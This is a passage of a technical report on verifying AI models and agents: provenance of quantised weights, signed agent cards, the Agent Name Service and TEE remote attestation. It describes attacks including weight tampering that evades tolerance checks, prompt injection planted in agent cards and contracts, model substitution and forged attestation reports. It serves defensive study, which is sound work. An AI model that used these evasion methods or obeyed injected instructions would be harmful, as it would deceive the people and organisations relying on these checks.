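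A new signature shows who made the copy. It doesn't show that the copy came from the model named on the page, or that its maker changed nothing else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a cheating quantiser can sign a tampered copy just as validly as an honest one. The copy needs a separate claim of descent, and the strongest way to check one is to repeat the quantisation and compare digests. They write the process as

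Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantised file and W the full-precision weights. θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each block of weights. C is the calibration file, a set of statistics about which weights matter most. M is everything that isn't weights, such as the tokenizer, and E is the environment, meaning the version of the quantising program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. A second person who lacks any one of these may get a different Q from an honest process.

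A survey in August 2026 covered the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of these, 198 contained suitable files, and none recorded the full environment. The source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of them, though in some cases the available weights were those of a fine-tuned model's parent.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose pages named the program version. Using only the published information, they matched one file exactly. After supplying two small missing details, they matched seven on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers. One detail was the publisher's exact recipe. The other was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and the addition after it into a single step, which changes the rounding. Turning the merging off gave identical files on both types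 of processor in their main comparison, with almost no measured loss of quality. They never found the environment that produced the eighth file.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. When it was recomputed from the same weights and sample text, none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. Quantising with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A claim that a quantised model descends from particular weights therefore has to include the digest of the calibration file, because a description of how to make the file isn't enough.

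When honest copies differ slightly from one computer to the next, a verifier has to accept approximate matches, which lets an attacker hide small changes. In tests by Liu and Tsai, an attacker could make small random changes to almost 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the tolerance. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. By editing the numbers for a single word, they made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every edit stayed below their detection threshold. If quantisation has only one possible output, any of these edits changes the digest. Even then, an exact match shows only that the quantisation was faithful, and a backdoor in the original weights would survive it.

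Their study doesn't cover fine-tuning. Repeating a fine-tuning run would require the training data, which companies often keep private. Even with the data, the trouble with the much smaller calibration step suggests an exact match would be difficult. For now, a user mostly has to trust the fine-tuner's signed claim.

Where there is no signed claim, a Cisco tool can estimate whether two models are related. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), it first compares the models' architectures and, if the result is unclear, looks for patterns in the weights that survive fine-tuning. This could expose a model that its publisher falsely describes as trained from scratch. The first stage looks crude because it treats two models with identical architecture specifications as related, although the article warns that independently trained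 models often share an architecture. Finding that two models are related also can't rule out tampering, since a tampered copy would resemble the original too.

### Signed statements about training data and tests

CoSAI divides the claims people might sign about a model into three kinds: the model has a certain digest, a certain process made it from certain inputs, or it has a certain property, such as a test score. An ordinary OMS signature makes only the first kind of claim. The signed statement has a field for further information, which the project plans to use for the other two. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac gives the examples of a test result and a statement that one model is a quantised copy of another. Google, which helped develop the software, also wants signed model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits.

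The current format allows one statement per file, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of signature files. Version 2 is meant to combine them, and Maruseac says it won't be released until the group has settled how to do that. An early proposal puts each signed statement on its own line of one file. He points out that somebody could delete a line, such as a poor test result. A signed list of all the statements would expose the deletion, but somebody would have to sign it again whenever an auditor added a result.

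The project also aims to sign datasets, agent cards and the instruction files that agents read. This should need little new code, because the software already treats a model as a folder of files. CoSAI suggests that users who catch a false statement trust its issuer less.

### Verification when a model starts

CoSAI recommends checking the signature as late as possible, ideally just before the computer loads the model from disk into memory. Checking that late is slow for large models. Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, timed the hashing of 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. The download took 2,220 seconds, and hashing the data as it arrived added no measurable time. Reading the files again afterwards to hash them brought the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more.

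He therefore proposes that KServe check models during the download, though the project was still reviewing the idea in July 2026. Under this design, another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check and before they are used. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, it loads the stored files again without a new check.

An attacker could substitute an older signed version, as with tool definitions, or a different model from the same publisher, and the signature would still verify. Kliukovkin's design therefore checks the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. It also refuses to start a model whose signature file is missing, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete that file.

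All of these checks need the files, which the law firm's agent doesn't have because it reaches the translation service through an API. The service could forward the publisher's genuine signature file, but the agent would have nothing to hash and compare with it. As with the translation program, the firm would need hardware evidence of which weights the service has loaded.

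## How does an agent prove which organisation stands behind it?

The law firm's agent can't examine a remote service's files, but it can try to find out which company runs it. A name in an agent card proves nothing by itself, since anyone can publish a card that lists a well-known translation company as the provider. The agent needs a link from the name to a key that only the company holds. Signatures in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) tie a card to a key. The Agent Name Service (ANS), a more recent proposal, ties keys to the domain names that organisations already use for their websites.

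### How A2A signs an agent card

An A2A agent normally publishes its card at a fixed address on its own website. The card lists the agent's skills, its address and the login methods it supports. According to *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation of the agent framework AG2, someone who alters a card can redirect requests to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, adds that attackers can hide instructions in a card's descriptions, as they can in tool descriptions.

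Signatures arrived in version 0.3 of the protocol in July 2025. Version 1.0, which became final around March 2026, settled how to make them:

1. The signer removes any existing signatures from the card and leaves out optional fields that nobody has set.
2. It converts the rest to the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, the same fixed form that MCPS uses for tool definitions.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header can also give a web address where clients can download the public key.
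4. It signs the header and the card together and adds the result to the card.

To check a signature, the client obtains the public key, repeats the first two steps on the card it received and verifies the signature against the result. Unlike the tool author's signature in MCPS, this one covers the whole card, so changing an address or login rule invalidates it. Programmers can easily leave out the wrong fields. In the specification's example, "streaming: false" stays in the signed text because the operator set it explicitly, but an empty list of extensions is left out. A client library that also left out "false" values would reject a genuine card.

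| Action | Status in A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| The operator signs the card | Optional |
| The signer uses the canonical form and names the algorithm and key | Required if it signs |
| The signer gives an address for the public key | Optional |
| The client checks at least one signature before trusting the card | Recommended |
| The client fetches keys over a secure connection | Recommended |
| The client refuses expired or revoked keys | Required |

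Because signing is optional, an attacker who alters a signed card can delete the signature. The client will notice only if it refuses all unsigned cards or knows that this operator signs its cards. Refusing unsigned cards could rule out many services. Some cards don't even follow the protocol, as Lane (2026) reported in July in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* after collecting cards for the directory APIs.io.

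### Where the client gets the key

Whoever signs a card also writes the signature's header, including the address for downloading the public key. An attacker could copy the translation company's card, replace the address for documents with its own, sign the copy with its own key and direct clients to its own website for the public key. The copy would still show the real company's name and pass every verification step, because no step compares the provider's name with the owner of the key.

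The client therefore needs an independent reason to accept a key. In A2A's Python software kit, the developer supplies the function that looks up keys. A function that downloads them from whatever address the header gives would accept the attacker's card. A safer one would accept only keys the firm had already stored, or keys from a domain it already associates with the company. Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

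If the card and the key both come from the company's own website, the signature adds little protection beyond the secure connection, for the same reason as in NVIDIA's model catalogue. A signature helps more when the card has passed through a directory or a cache, because it stays with the card, while the secure connection protects the card only during the download.

Even a card from the right company may not describe the program that answers, because nothing inherently ties the card's contents to the running software (Red Hat, *Who's really calling?*, 2026). Inside one organisation, the platform that starts the programs can supply the link. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes Rossoctl, a system that gives every running agent a cryptographic identity using the SPIFFE standard and checks that identity before trusting the agent's card. The law firm and the translation company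 don't share a platform, so each needs a way to check the other's identity from outside.

### Registration with the Agent Name Service

Strangers on the internet already recognise each other by domain name, and the Agent Name Service (ANS) builds agent identities on the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates a name such as translate.example.com into a network address. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first version. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft of 13 April 2026, simplified the names and added the two certificates and the transparency log.

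Version 3.2.0 of the translation service would have the name ans://v3.2.0.translate.example.com. Its operator would register it as follows.

1. The operator sends a registration authority its domain, the version number, at least one address for requests and a public key for the agent. It keeps the private key to itself.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain. It issues a random value, and the operator has to place it in the domain's DNS records or on its web server. Websites can obtain ordinary certificates by the same method.
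3. The operator receives two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate for translate.example.com, unless the operator already has one. A private certificate authority issues the identity certificate for the full name, including the version.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration, with the digests of both certificates, and the transparency log adds it permanently.
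5. The operator publishes DNS records that give the agent's protocol and the address of its card, link to the log entry and state the digest of the server certificate.

The ANS design needs a private certificate authority because the rules for public authorities forbid ans:// names in website certificates. A client can check an identity certificate only if it accepts the private authority's root certificate, which the ANS software kit installs. Anyone who tampered with the kit could therefore change which authorities its users trust.

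When the law firm's agent connects, the service sends its server certificate and the agent replies with its identity certificate. The service learns which registered version of the agent is calling, but the agent learns only the service's domain. To find the service's version, the agent looks up the service's log entry and compares the server certificate with the one recorded there. However, during an upgrade the old and new versions can both stay registered with the same server certificate, and there is no deadline for retiring the old one. The firm then can't tell from a match whether 3.1.0 or 3.2.0 is answering.

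### Bronze, Silver and Gold checks

ANS defines three levels of verification, each of which includes the checks of the level above it in the table.

| Level | Check | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The client validates the server certificate, as a browser does | Somebody who controlled the domain obtained this certificate |
| Silver | The client compares the certificate with the digest in the domain's signed DNS records | Whoever manages the domain's records published this certificate, so one that a careless authority issued to somebody else fails |
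| Gold | The client verifies the registration in the transparency log | The registration took place, and a later change to the record would be detectable |

The levels describe what a client checked, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. An agent that never registered with ANS can pass Bronze with an ordinary website certificate.

The client can do the Gold check without a copy of the log. The log computes a digest of every entry, combines the digests in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one digest, called the root, remains, which it signs. To prove that a log of n entries includes a particular entry, it sends ⌈log₂ n⌉ digests, which the client combines with the entry's own digest. The result should equal the signed root. For a billion entries, the log sends 30 digests of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes.

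A client may complete fewer checks than it intended. If it can't reach the log, it falls back to the Silver checks and records the downgrade. If the DNS records have no valid signatures, it falls back to ordinary certificate validation, which is Bronze. The law firm's agent should probably not upload a confidential contract after a fallback, but the draft leaves that decision to the client.

### Status in 2026

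ANS is not an internet standard. In June 2026 the IETF listed the draft by Courtney and colleagues as an individual submission with no sponsor in the organisation. The draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026, so anyone building on it after that date should check for a newer revision.

The main commercial backer of ANS is GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs Courtney. webhosting.today's *GoDaddy Joins a Second AI Agent Identity Consortium* (2026) reports that GoDaddy announced a partnership on agent identity with the internet company Cloudflare on 7 April, and joined a Hashgraph Online programme of more than 30 companies on 7 May. *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation* reports that GoDaddy promised to hand over its own implementation of ANS to the foundation, which hosts open-source projects. On 23 June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its "intent to launch"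 ANS.

In the draft, Courtney and colleagues limit the protocol to establishing who the agent is, and they list evidence about the running program as future work. The draft therefore doesn't fully support the announcement's claim that users will be able to verify what permissions an agent has and "whether its code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged".

Other groups are building on DNS. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, a project for finding agents through DNS, on 27 May, with GoDaddy and Cloudflare among its first members. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), a draft of 2 September, proposes a DNS record that gives the location of a domain's agent, and a test that the agent's server holds a particular key. A client still has to know which domain belongs to the company it is looking for.

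### Objections to domain-based identity

An agent's identity under ANS depends on the security of its domain. An attacker who takes over the translation company's account with its DNS provider can pass the domain check, obtain both certificates and register their own agent at the company's real address. The draft also requires the registration authority to revoke the existing registration when a different operator registers at the same domain. This rule makes sense when a domain has a new owner, but here it would cancel the genuine agent's registration, and the impostor could pass the Gold check. The company could still see what had happened in the log.

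The designers publicly defend ANS on the grounds that DNS is proven and open to everyone. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, co-author Vineeth Sai Narajala says the team extended the internet's existing trust because it saw no need to invent a replacement. Wei Chen of Infoblox, a company that sells DNS products, adds that ANS has no gatekeeper. These arguments concern who controls the naming scheme and don't cover a company that has lost control of its domain. Chen's point also holds only for a later stage. The draft describes a first phase with a single registration authority, and the software kit installs the root certificate from that authority's private certificate authority. Support for competing authorities that recognise one another is future work.

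One company may also run both the registration authority and the log, and could then record a false registration without an independent check. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main remedy is to publish the log's root digest regularly on a distributed ledger that neither operator controls. That would expose anyone who later backdated or removed an entry, but not a registration that was false from the start, because the digest would cover it like any other entry. They also propose letting one company register agents and another run the log, which would help more, provided the log's operator checks something beyond the first company's signature.

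The weak point of the Silver and Gold checks is that they depend on DNSSEC, the system for signing DNS records, which most domain owners have not turned on. Without it, a client can't rely on the certificate digest in DNS. If the translation company's domain is unsigned, its agent can't get past Bronze, however carefully the company registered. The registration authority only warns the applicant and records the missing signatures in the log. Requiring DNSSEC would have strengthened the checks but excluded most potential users.

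Look-alike names are harder to deal with. In their draft, Courtney and colleagues describe a company's payment agent that is about to send $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. ANS would accept the attacker's domain as readily as the supplier's, because the minimum registration doesn't check the organisation, and the attacker's agent could pass at Gold level.

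The designers let operators add evidence of the organisation, but don't require it. An operator can use a server certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation, or give the organisation's Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for registered organisations. Either would raise the agent's score with a trust index, a separate rating service. These additions protect a client that insists on them and knows which organisation it wants. If the law firm has the translation company's identifier from an earlier contract, it can check that the agent gives the same one, but a client agent that has just found the company in a directory has no earlier identifier to check against.

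If a hosting platform registers the translation company's agent under the platform's own domain, the domain identifies the platform, not the company. The draft suggests that the company sign a statement authorising the platform to register on its behalf.

### Decentralised identifiers and selective disclosure

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its holder can create without a registrar or certificate authority. In the simplest kind, the identifier is derived from a public key, and the holder proves ownership by signing a random message with the matching private key. No authority can withdraw the identifier, or restore it if the holder loses the key. It also contains no name that the law firm would recognise, and a dishonest operator can escape a bad record by creating a new identifier. Other kinds rely on an outside system, such as a domain name for did:web or the Ethereum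 blockchain for did:ethr. Courtney and colleagues argue that DIDs have no built-in public log or way to find agents, but an operator can add a DID to its ANS registration as further evidence of identity.

An ordinary agent card shows all its contents to everybody who fetches it, so observers can also recognise the same agent in different places. *Agent-SD-JWT*, an IETF draft from February 2026, addresses this privacy problem by applying an existing technique, selective disclosure, to agent cards. The issuer adds a random value to each field, computes a digest of the two together, and signs the list of digests. The agent then shows a caller only the fields it chooses, with their random values, and the caller checks that their digests are on the signed list. The translation service could prove that it handles Hungarian legal texts without revealing its other specialities.

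The caller may not see every field. A hidden field might state that a subcontractor handles long documents, and the law firm's agent would not see it unless the issuer had made that field impossible to hide. The caller must also know the issuer's key in advance, so the technique still needs a trust root. The IETF lists the draft as inactive and replaced by a successor with a new name.

### Control of a name and a key

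If the translation service passes the Gold check, the law firm can conclude that somebody who controlled translate.example.com registered an agent there, and that the server now answering holds the private key for the certificate recorded at registration. If the firm already knows that the domain belongs to the translation company, it also knows which company to hold responsible.

Registration establishes less about an agent's program than about the organisation behind it. Courtney and colleagues require a new registration for every change to an agent's software, but, as with ETDI's version numbers, the operator decides whether to report a change. Monitoring services compare the agent's DNS records, published ANS card and linked schemas with the registered versions, but they don't inspect its code. An operator that doesn't report a change therefore keeps its two certificates and its log entry.

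An ANS card can also list credentials from other parties, such as audit reports, but the registration authority doesn't judge them. The draft's sample card lists two credentials, one from an outside auditor and the other, an inventory of software components, from the operator itself. The authority also doesn't test the agent before issuing its identity certificate, so the translation service would receive one even if it had never translated a document or sold the contracts it was given to a competitor.

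## How can a remote component prove what it is running now?

The Agent Name Service can lead the law firm's agent to the right company, but the company decides which program answers. To identify the program, the agent needs remote attestation, in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) supplies signed evidence of the code it has loaded. The digest of that code is called the measurement.

### Roles in remote attestation

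Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for this. The IETF published their document as RFC 9334, for information rather than as a standard. Its main terms are:

- The attester is the system whose state is in question, such as the TEE that runs the translation service.
- Evidence is the set of claims that the attester produces about itself, including the measurement and the firmware version.
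- An endorser vouches for the attester's ability to produce genuine evidence. This is usually the chip maker.
- A reference value is a known good value to compare the evidence with. For example, the audit firm could publish the digest of version 3.2 of the translation program.
- The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision. Here it is the law firm's agent.

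The agent can check the evidence itself or use a separate verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to use a separate verifier. In the passport model, the translation service sends its evidence to the verifier once and shows the signed result to each client. In the background-check model, the agent receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier that it trusts. A passport saves work but becomes outdated. In both models the agent needs to trust only the verifier's key, not every chip maker's, but a hacked verifier could approve any program.

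### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the law firm's agent does its own checking. An exchange with the translation service could go like this:

1. The TEE loads the translation program, and the hardware records the measurement. The program creates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
2. The agent connects, receives the public key K and sends a nonce n, a random number that it has never used before.
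3. The program asks the platform for a report and supplies a digest of K and n together. The platform adds the measurement, the firmware version and the debug status, and signs everything with its attestation key.
4. The agent follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root key, which it already has, and checks the signature.
5. It compares the measurement with the reference value, rejects outdated firmware and makes sure that debugging is off.
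6. It computes the digest of K and n itself. If the result matches the one in the report, it uploads the contract over this connection.

The signed report is R = (m, v, d, H(K ‖ n)), where m is the measurement, v the firmware version, d the debug status and H(K ‖ n) the digest of K and n joined together. The agent accepts R only if the signature traces back to the chip maker, m is on the list of reference values, v is recent enough, d is "off", and the digest matches the one the agent computes from the K and n of its own connection. Skipping any of these checks allows a different attack.

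| Missing check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The nonce | The service sends an old report, signed before somebody stole its private key |
| The connection key | An impostor passes on a report from a genuine TEE elsewhere and reads the contract itself |
| The chip maker's signature chain | Anybody can invent a measurement and sign it with their own key |
| The firmware version | A genuine chip passes although its old firmware has known flaws |
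| The debug status | The operator may be able to look inside a TEE that is running in debug mode |
| The reference value | A genuine TEE passes while running a program that copies every contract |

The nonce proves only that the platform signed the report after the agent sent the number, not when the measurement took place. A report signed a second ago may contain a measurement from three weeks ago, when the service last started. The state could also change just after signing. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to the nonce. One is a signed timestamp, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. The other is an identifier that a third party regularly sends to both sides, so a verifier with many attesters doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each.

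### Connections that end outside the TEE

Binding the report to the connection key works only if the encrypted connection runs all the way into the TEE. On many websites it ends earlier, at a load balancer or content delivery network that decrypts the traffic and re-encrypts it for the server behind it. The agent then sees the intermediary's public key, which doesn't match the report. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) estimate that this affects most real deployments. Their paper, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, is a public review draft from May 2026 by the non-profit research organisation MITRE and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

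The simplest remedy is a load balancer that forwards connections without decrypting them, but it then can't use the contents of a request to choose a server. The agent and the TEE can also set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the report to that channel's key. Some services already do this, but there is no standard for it. If the translation company runs the load balancer itself, it can attest the load balancer too, but the law firm then has to trust the load balancer as well.

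According to Spina and colleagues, an industry group's formal analysis proved that some designs sending the report during the connection's opening handshake are open to relay attacks, while sending it after the handshake is secure against them. A client that resumes an earlier connection skips the full handshake and may rely on an old report. The draft suggests that services switch off resumption, limit it to one attestation interval, or have clients check the current status first.

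### What the main platforms measure

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer, from the cloud provider that hosts it. AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that an Amazon cloud customer can split off from one of its own servers. NVIDIA's confidential computing protects data in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which usually run large language models.

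| Platform | What the evidence covers | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, measurements that its software adds later, and the platform's security version | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial contents and the firmware version | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Separate digests of the whole image, the operating system kernel and the application | Amazon, which also runs the cloud |
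| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | The GPU's model, firmware and driver versions, and whether its confidential mode is on | NVIDIA, and the maker of the processor that controls the GPU |

Trusting AMD includes trusting its firmware, its microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) and the cryptography the design uses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the platform, emphasises that nothing else in the cloud needs to be trusted, but notes that the hardware protects the environment and not the program inside it. A virtual machine contains an entire operating system, so a flaw in any privileged part of it can expose the contracts.

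The hardware often measures only the first software to load. For the evidence to reach the translation program, each layer must measure the next before starting it. For example, the startup firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's kernel. If one layer skips this step, the evidence does not cover the layers above it.

Amazon both signs the evidence for machines on its cloud and operates those machines. A Nitro attestation can therefore protect the contracts from the translation company's administrators, but the law firm still has to trust Amazon. Spina and colleagues propose that services state which of three kinds of trust their evidence requires: trust in the chip maker's keys alone, in those keys and a cloud provider's checking service, or in a checking service that the chip maker runs. They expect most end users to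 accept only the first kind, because those users didn't choose the cloud provider. A service that uses NVIDIA's online checking service for its GPUs would not meet that standard, even if its processor did. A server with eight GPUs also needs eight reports, and if any report fails the check, the whole machine should fail.

Running models in a TEE slows them moderately where researchers have measured it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, cites benchmarks with 4–8% lower throughput on H100 GPUs, and a smaller loss when the GPU handles more requests at once. It also cites a 22% overhead for running models on devices with Arm's newer TEE technology, CCA. A chat system on Microsoft's confidential virtual machines had negligible overhead with models of more than 30 billion weights. Cryptographic methods that compute on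 encrypted data without a TEE are 100 to 10,000 times slower. Most of the GPU benchmarks cover models of up to 70 billion weights, and it is unclear how much the overhead grows with larger models or when many agents share the GPUs.

Forough and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research company IDC, in which 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The figures cover all uses of the technology, not just AI agents.

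### What an agent loads after the measurement

Attestation suits programs that stay the same after they start, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on material that arrives later, including the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool descriptions. Forough and colleagues explain that an ordinary service keeps its logic separate from its data, whereas an agent's language model decides what to do next by reading the data. A Hungarian contract could contain hidden instructions for the translation agent to email its other documents to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the TEE will still be running the measured program correctly, and the attestation will remain valid.

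Spina and colleagues propose measuring more of what the agent loads. The operator would keep system prompts and filter rules in separate files so that the TEE can record their digests, and would sign a list of approved document databases. Monitoring software would flag connections to any other database. This works for files that the operator can fix in advance, but the firm's contracts and the agent's memories have no reference value because nobody knows their contents beforehand. Agents written in Python and similar languages can also load or generate code while running, which the usual measurements may not capture.

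Frequent updates are another difficulty. If the translation company releases two versions a week, the audit firm has to review and publish about 104 reference values a year. The law firm could instead accept any version the company signs, but it would then be trusting the company's word again. Old versions found to have flaws also have to come off the list of accepted versions, because they still produce genuine evidence. Similarly, an operator can restore an agent's memory from an earlier copy, and the agent will attest correctly while working with outdated instructions.

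The attested program may also send the text elsewhere. Many agents are small programs that call a large model through another company's API. If the translation service works this way, its TEE protects each contract only until the program sends it to the model provider. An auditor who read the code could report that it makes such calls, but the firm would need separate evidence about the provider's system.

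Forough and colleagues call this compound attestation and list it among the open problems. The law firm's agent may have verified the translation service, which may have verified the model provider, but no current TEE design can natively combine the two checks into one that the firm can rely on. Even with evidence for every component, the firm would know only which code was running at each step, not whether the last component was still doing what the firm had asked the first one to do.

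Omega, which Forough and colleagues describe as one of the more complete designs, runs agents on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. It treats agents, models and tools as untrusted until it has measured them, and checks a written policy before every tool call. Each agent's messages include a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, which other agents can use to decide whether to work with that agent. In long delegation chains, Omega doesn't fully establish where a result came from or whether it is recent.

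### Checking again while the program runs

Spina and colleagues call for continuous attestation, in which services repeat the checks for as long as they run. They divide the evidence into a platform layer for the hardware and firmware, an image layer for the installed software, and a runtime layer for what the software does after it starts. Runtime checks look for changes to the operating system's kernel, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses. Each layer receives a verdict of "pass" or "fail", and the runtime layer can also receive an "alert". If any layer fails, the overall verdict is "fail". The system then withdraws the service's keys, and the operator should replace the machine instead of repairing it.

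By default, the checks run every 60 seconds. A service that stops reporting should fail after two intervals (120 seconds), so an attacker can't hide a problem by cutting the connection. Each signed verdict also carries a number that only goes up, and receivers reject any verdict whose number isn't higher than the last one, so an attacker can't reuse an old "pass".

The interval between checks limits the law firm's protection. If an intruder takes control just after a check, up to a minute can pass before the next one could detect it, and uploading a contract takes only a few seconds. Continuous attestation would still considerably shorten the exposure of a service that processes forty contracts overnight, provided the agent checks the current verdict before each upload.

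The runtime layer can also miss an attack. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that it won't detect an intruder who stays within the program's normal behaviour, hides data in permitted traffic, or only changes a value in memory, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. Their basic kernel checks also miss some ways of redirecting the kernel's functions, so they ask each service to disclose which detection methods it uses.

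The software that evaluates the evidence runs inside the protected boundary or next to it. This keeps private data from leaving and avoids exporting gigabytes of memory for every check, but the law firm would see only a summary. If the software is badly configured, it could sign a false "pass", so the draft recommends also recording a digest of its configuration. The draft describes an architecture, and its open-source reference implementation is still to come.

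### Detecting a different model behind an API

The law firm may also want to know which language model is translating. A company could advertise a large model and save money by sending some work to a smaller one. If the model runs inside a TEE, the evidence can include a digest of the weights, which the firm can compare with the publisher's signed manifest. To avoid hashing the weights at every start, Spina and colleagues suggest storing them with authenticated encryption, so that decryption fails if anybody has changed the file. The TEE has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check takes little extra time.

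A TEE can also check calculations that it hands to an unprotected GPU. Forough and colleagues describe Slalom, an early system in which the GPU multiplies large matrices, which is most of a neural network's computation, and the TEE verifies the results. To test whether C = AB for n × n matrices, the TEE picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps, compared with roughly n³ for ordinary multiplication, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. If A contains the model's weights, a correct result shows that the GPU used those weights.

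Without a TEE, a client can only test the model from outside. It sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a copy of the model that it runs itself, and compares how often each answer comes up. Suppose the genuine model completes a sentence with a particular word with probability p, and the substitute does so with probability q. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, the client needs about

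n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers from each side. If p is 0.60 and q is 0.50, that is about 385 answers. If q is 0.58, it is about 9,500. A much smaller model is therefore easy to expose, but a lightly compressed copy of the right one is not, unless the client combines results from many prompts.

The test also needs a trusted copy, which rules out models whose developers keep the weights private. A difference doesn't prove cheating, because a hidden system prompt or other settings can also change the answers. A provider that recognises the test prompts could send only those to the genuine model. The test would probably miss a targeted change, such as Liu and Tsai's edit to a single word, since ordinary prompts rarely touch the altered part.

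### Attacks on TEEs from 2024 to 2026

All of this assumes that the hardware protects its secrets, but since 2024 researchers have repeatedly shown that it sometimes doesn't. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists two attacks on Intel TDX in 2024, along with one that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported a weakness in how AMD processors check microcode signatures. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP, in which case the law firm would have been trusting code that AMD didn't write.

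Other attacks require physical access to the machine. One, BadRAM, defeated protections in AMD's design by giving the processor false information about its memory. AMD responded by adding a startup check. The attestation report shows whether the check was completed, so verifiers can require it.

In the TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some were attestation keys, including keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could also use stolen attestation keys to run AI workloads without any TEE protection on systems that rely on NVIDIA's confidential computing. A forum post, *Physical integrity,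 attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the researchers forged a TDX report that contained meaningless measurements but still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

The researchers had therefore broken the guarantees that the TEE's memory is secret and that its evidence is true. Intel (2025) confirmed that the work extended earlier attacks to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors, but said its technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. According to the forum post, Intel can't repair its memory encryption with a microcode update.

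*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that these attacks confirm the decision to leave physical access out of scope. That decision is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider's locked data centre. It is less reassuring for the law firm, which doesn't know where the translation company keeps its servers and may need protection from the company itself.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that an attacker may not need physical access. AMD derives each processor's attestation key from a secret in the chip and the current firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware can't pass as an updated one. The researchers used software alone to extract this secret from Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An operator who has the secret can compute the key for an up-to-date firmware version and sign reports that hide the firmware actually in use.

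Spina and colleagues also leave protection against physical attacks to the cloud provider. Their May 2026 draft describes the hardware's signing key as "not extractable", although TEE.fail had already disproved this for several current processors. The draft's continuous attestation system depends on that key, so repeating the checks every minute wouldn't expose an attacker who can use it to sign the answers.

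### What one leaked key means

Someone with a leaked attestation key can sign a report that contains any measurement. They can use an ordinary computer to run a program that copies every contract, then put the audited program's digest in the report, along with the law firm's nonce and their own connection key. The agent's six steps would all succeed. The audit firm's claim about version 3.2 would still be accurate, but the agent would no longer have evidence that version 3.2 was answering.

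A verifier usually accepts any processor that the chip maker has certified, so an attacker with a key from one processor can sign false evidence for a fake copy of any service on that platform. The attacker can run the fake translation service on their own machine, without breaking into the company's server. Some services automatically release decryption keys or private model weights to any TEE with the right measurement, so they would also release them to the attacker. The stolen key can't decrypt other machines' memory.

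A leaked key also makes old reports unreliable as evidence, because nobody can tell from a stored report whether the hardware or the thief signed it, and the thief can backdate a forgery. A transparency log entry made before the theft would show that a report already existed then, but this helps only if somebody knows when the theft happened. Once the chip maker learns of the leak, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocations will then reject new reports signed with the key.

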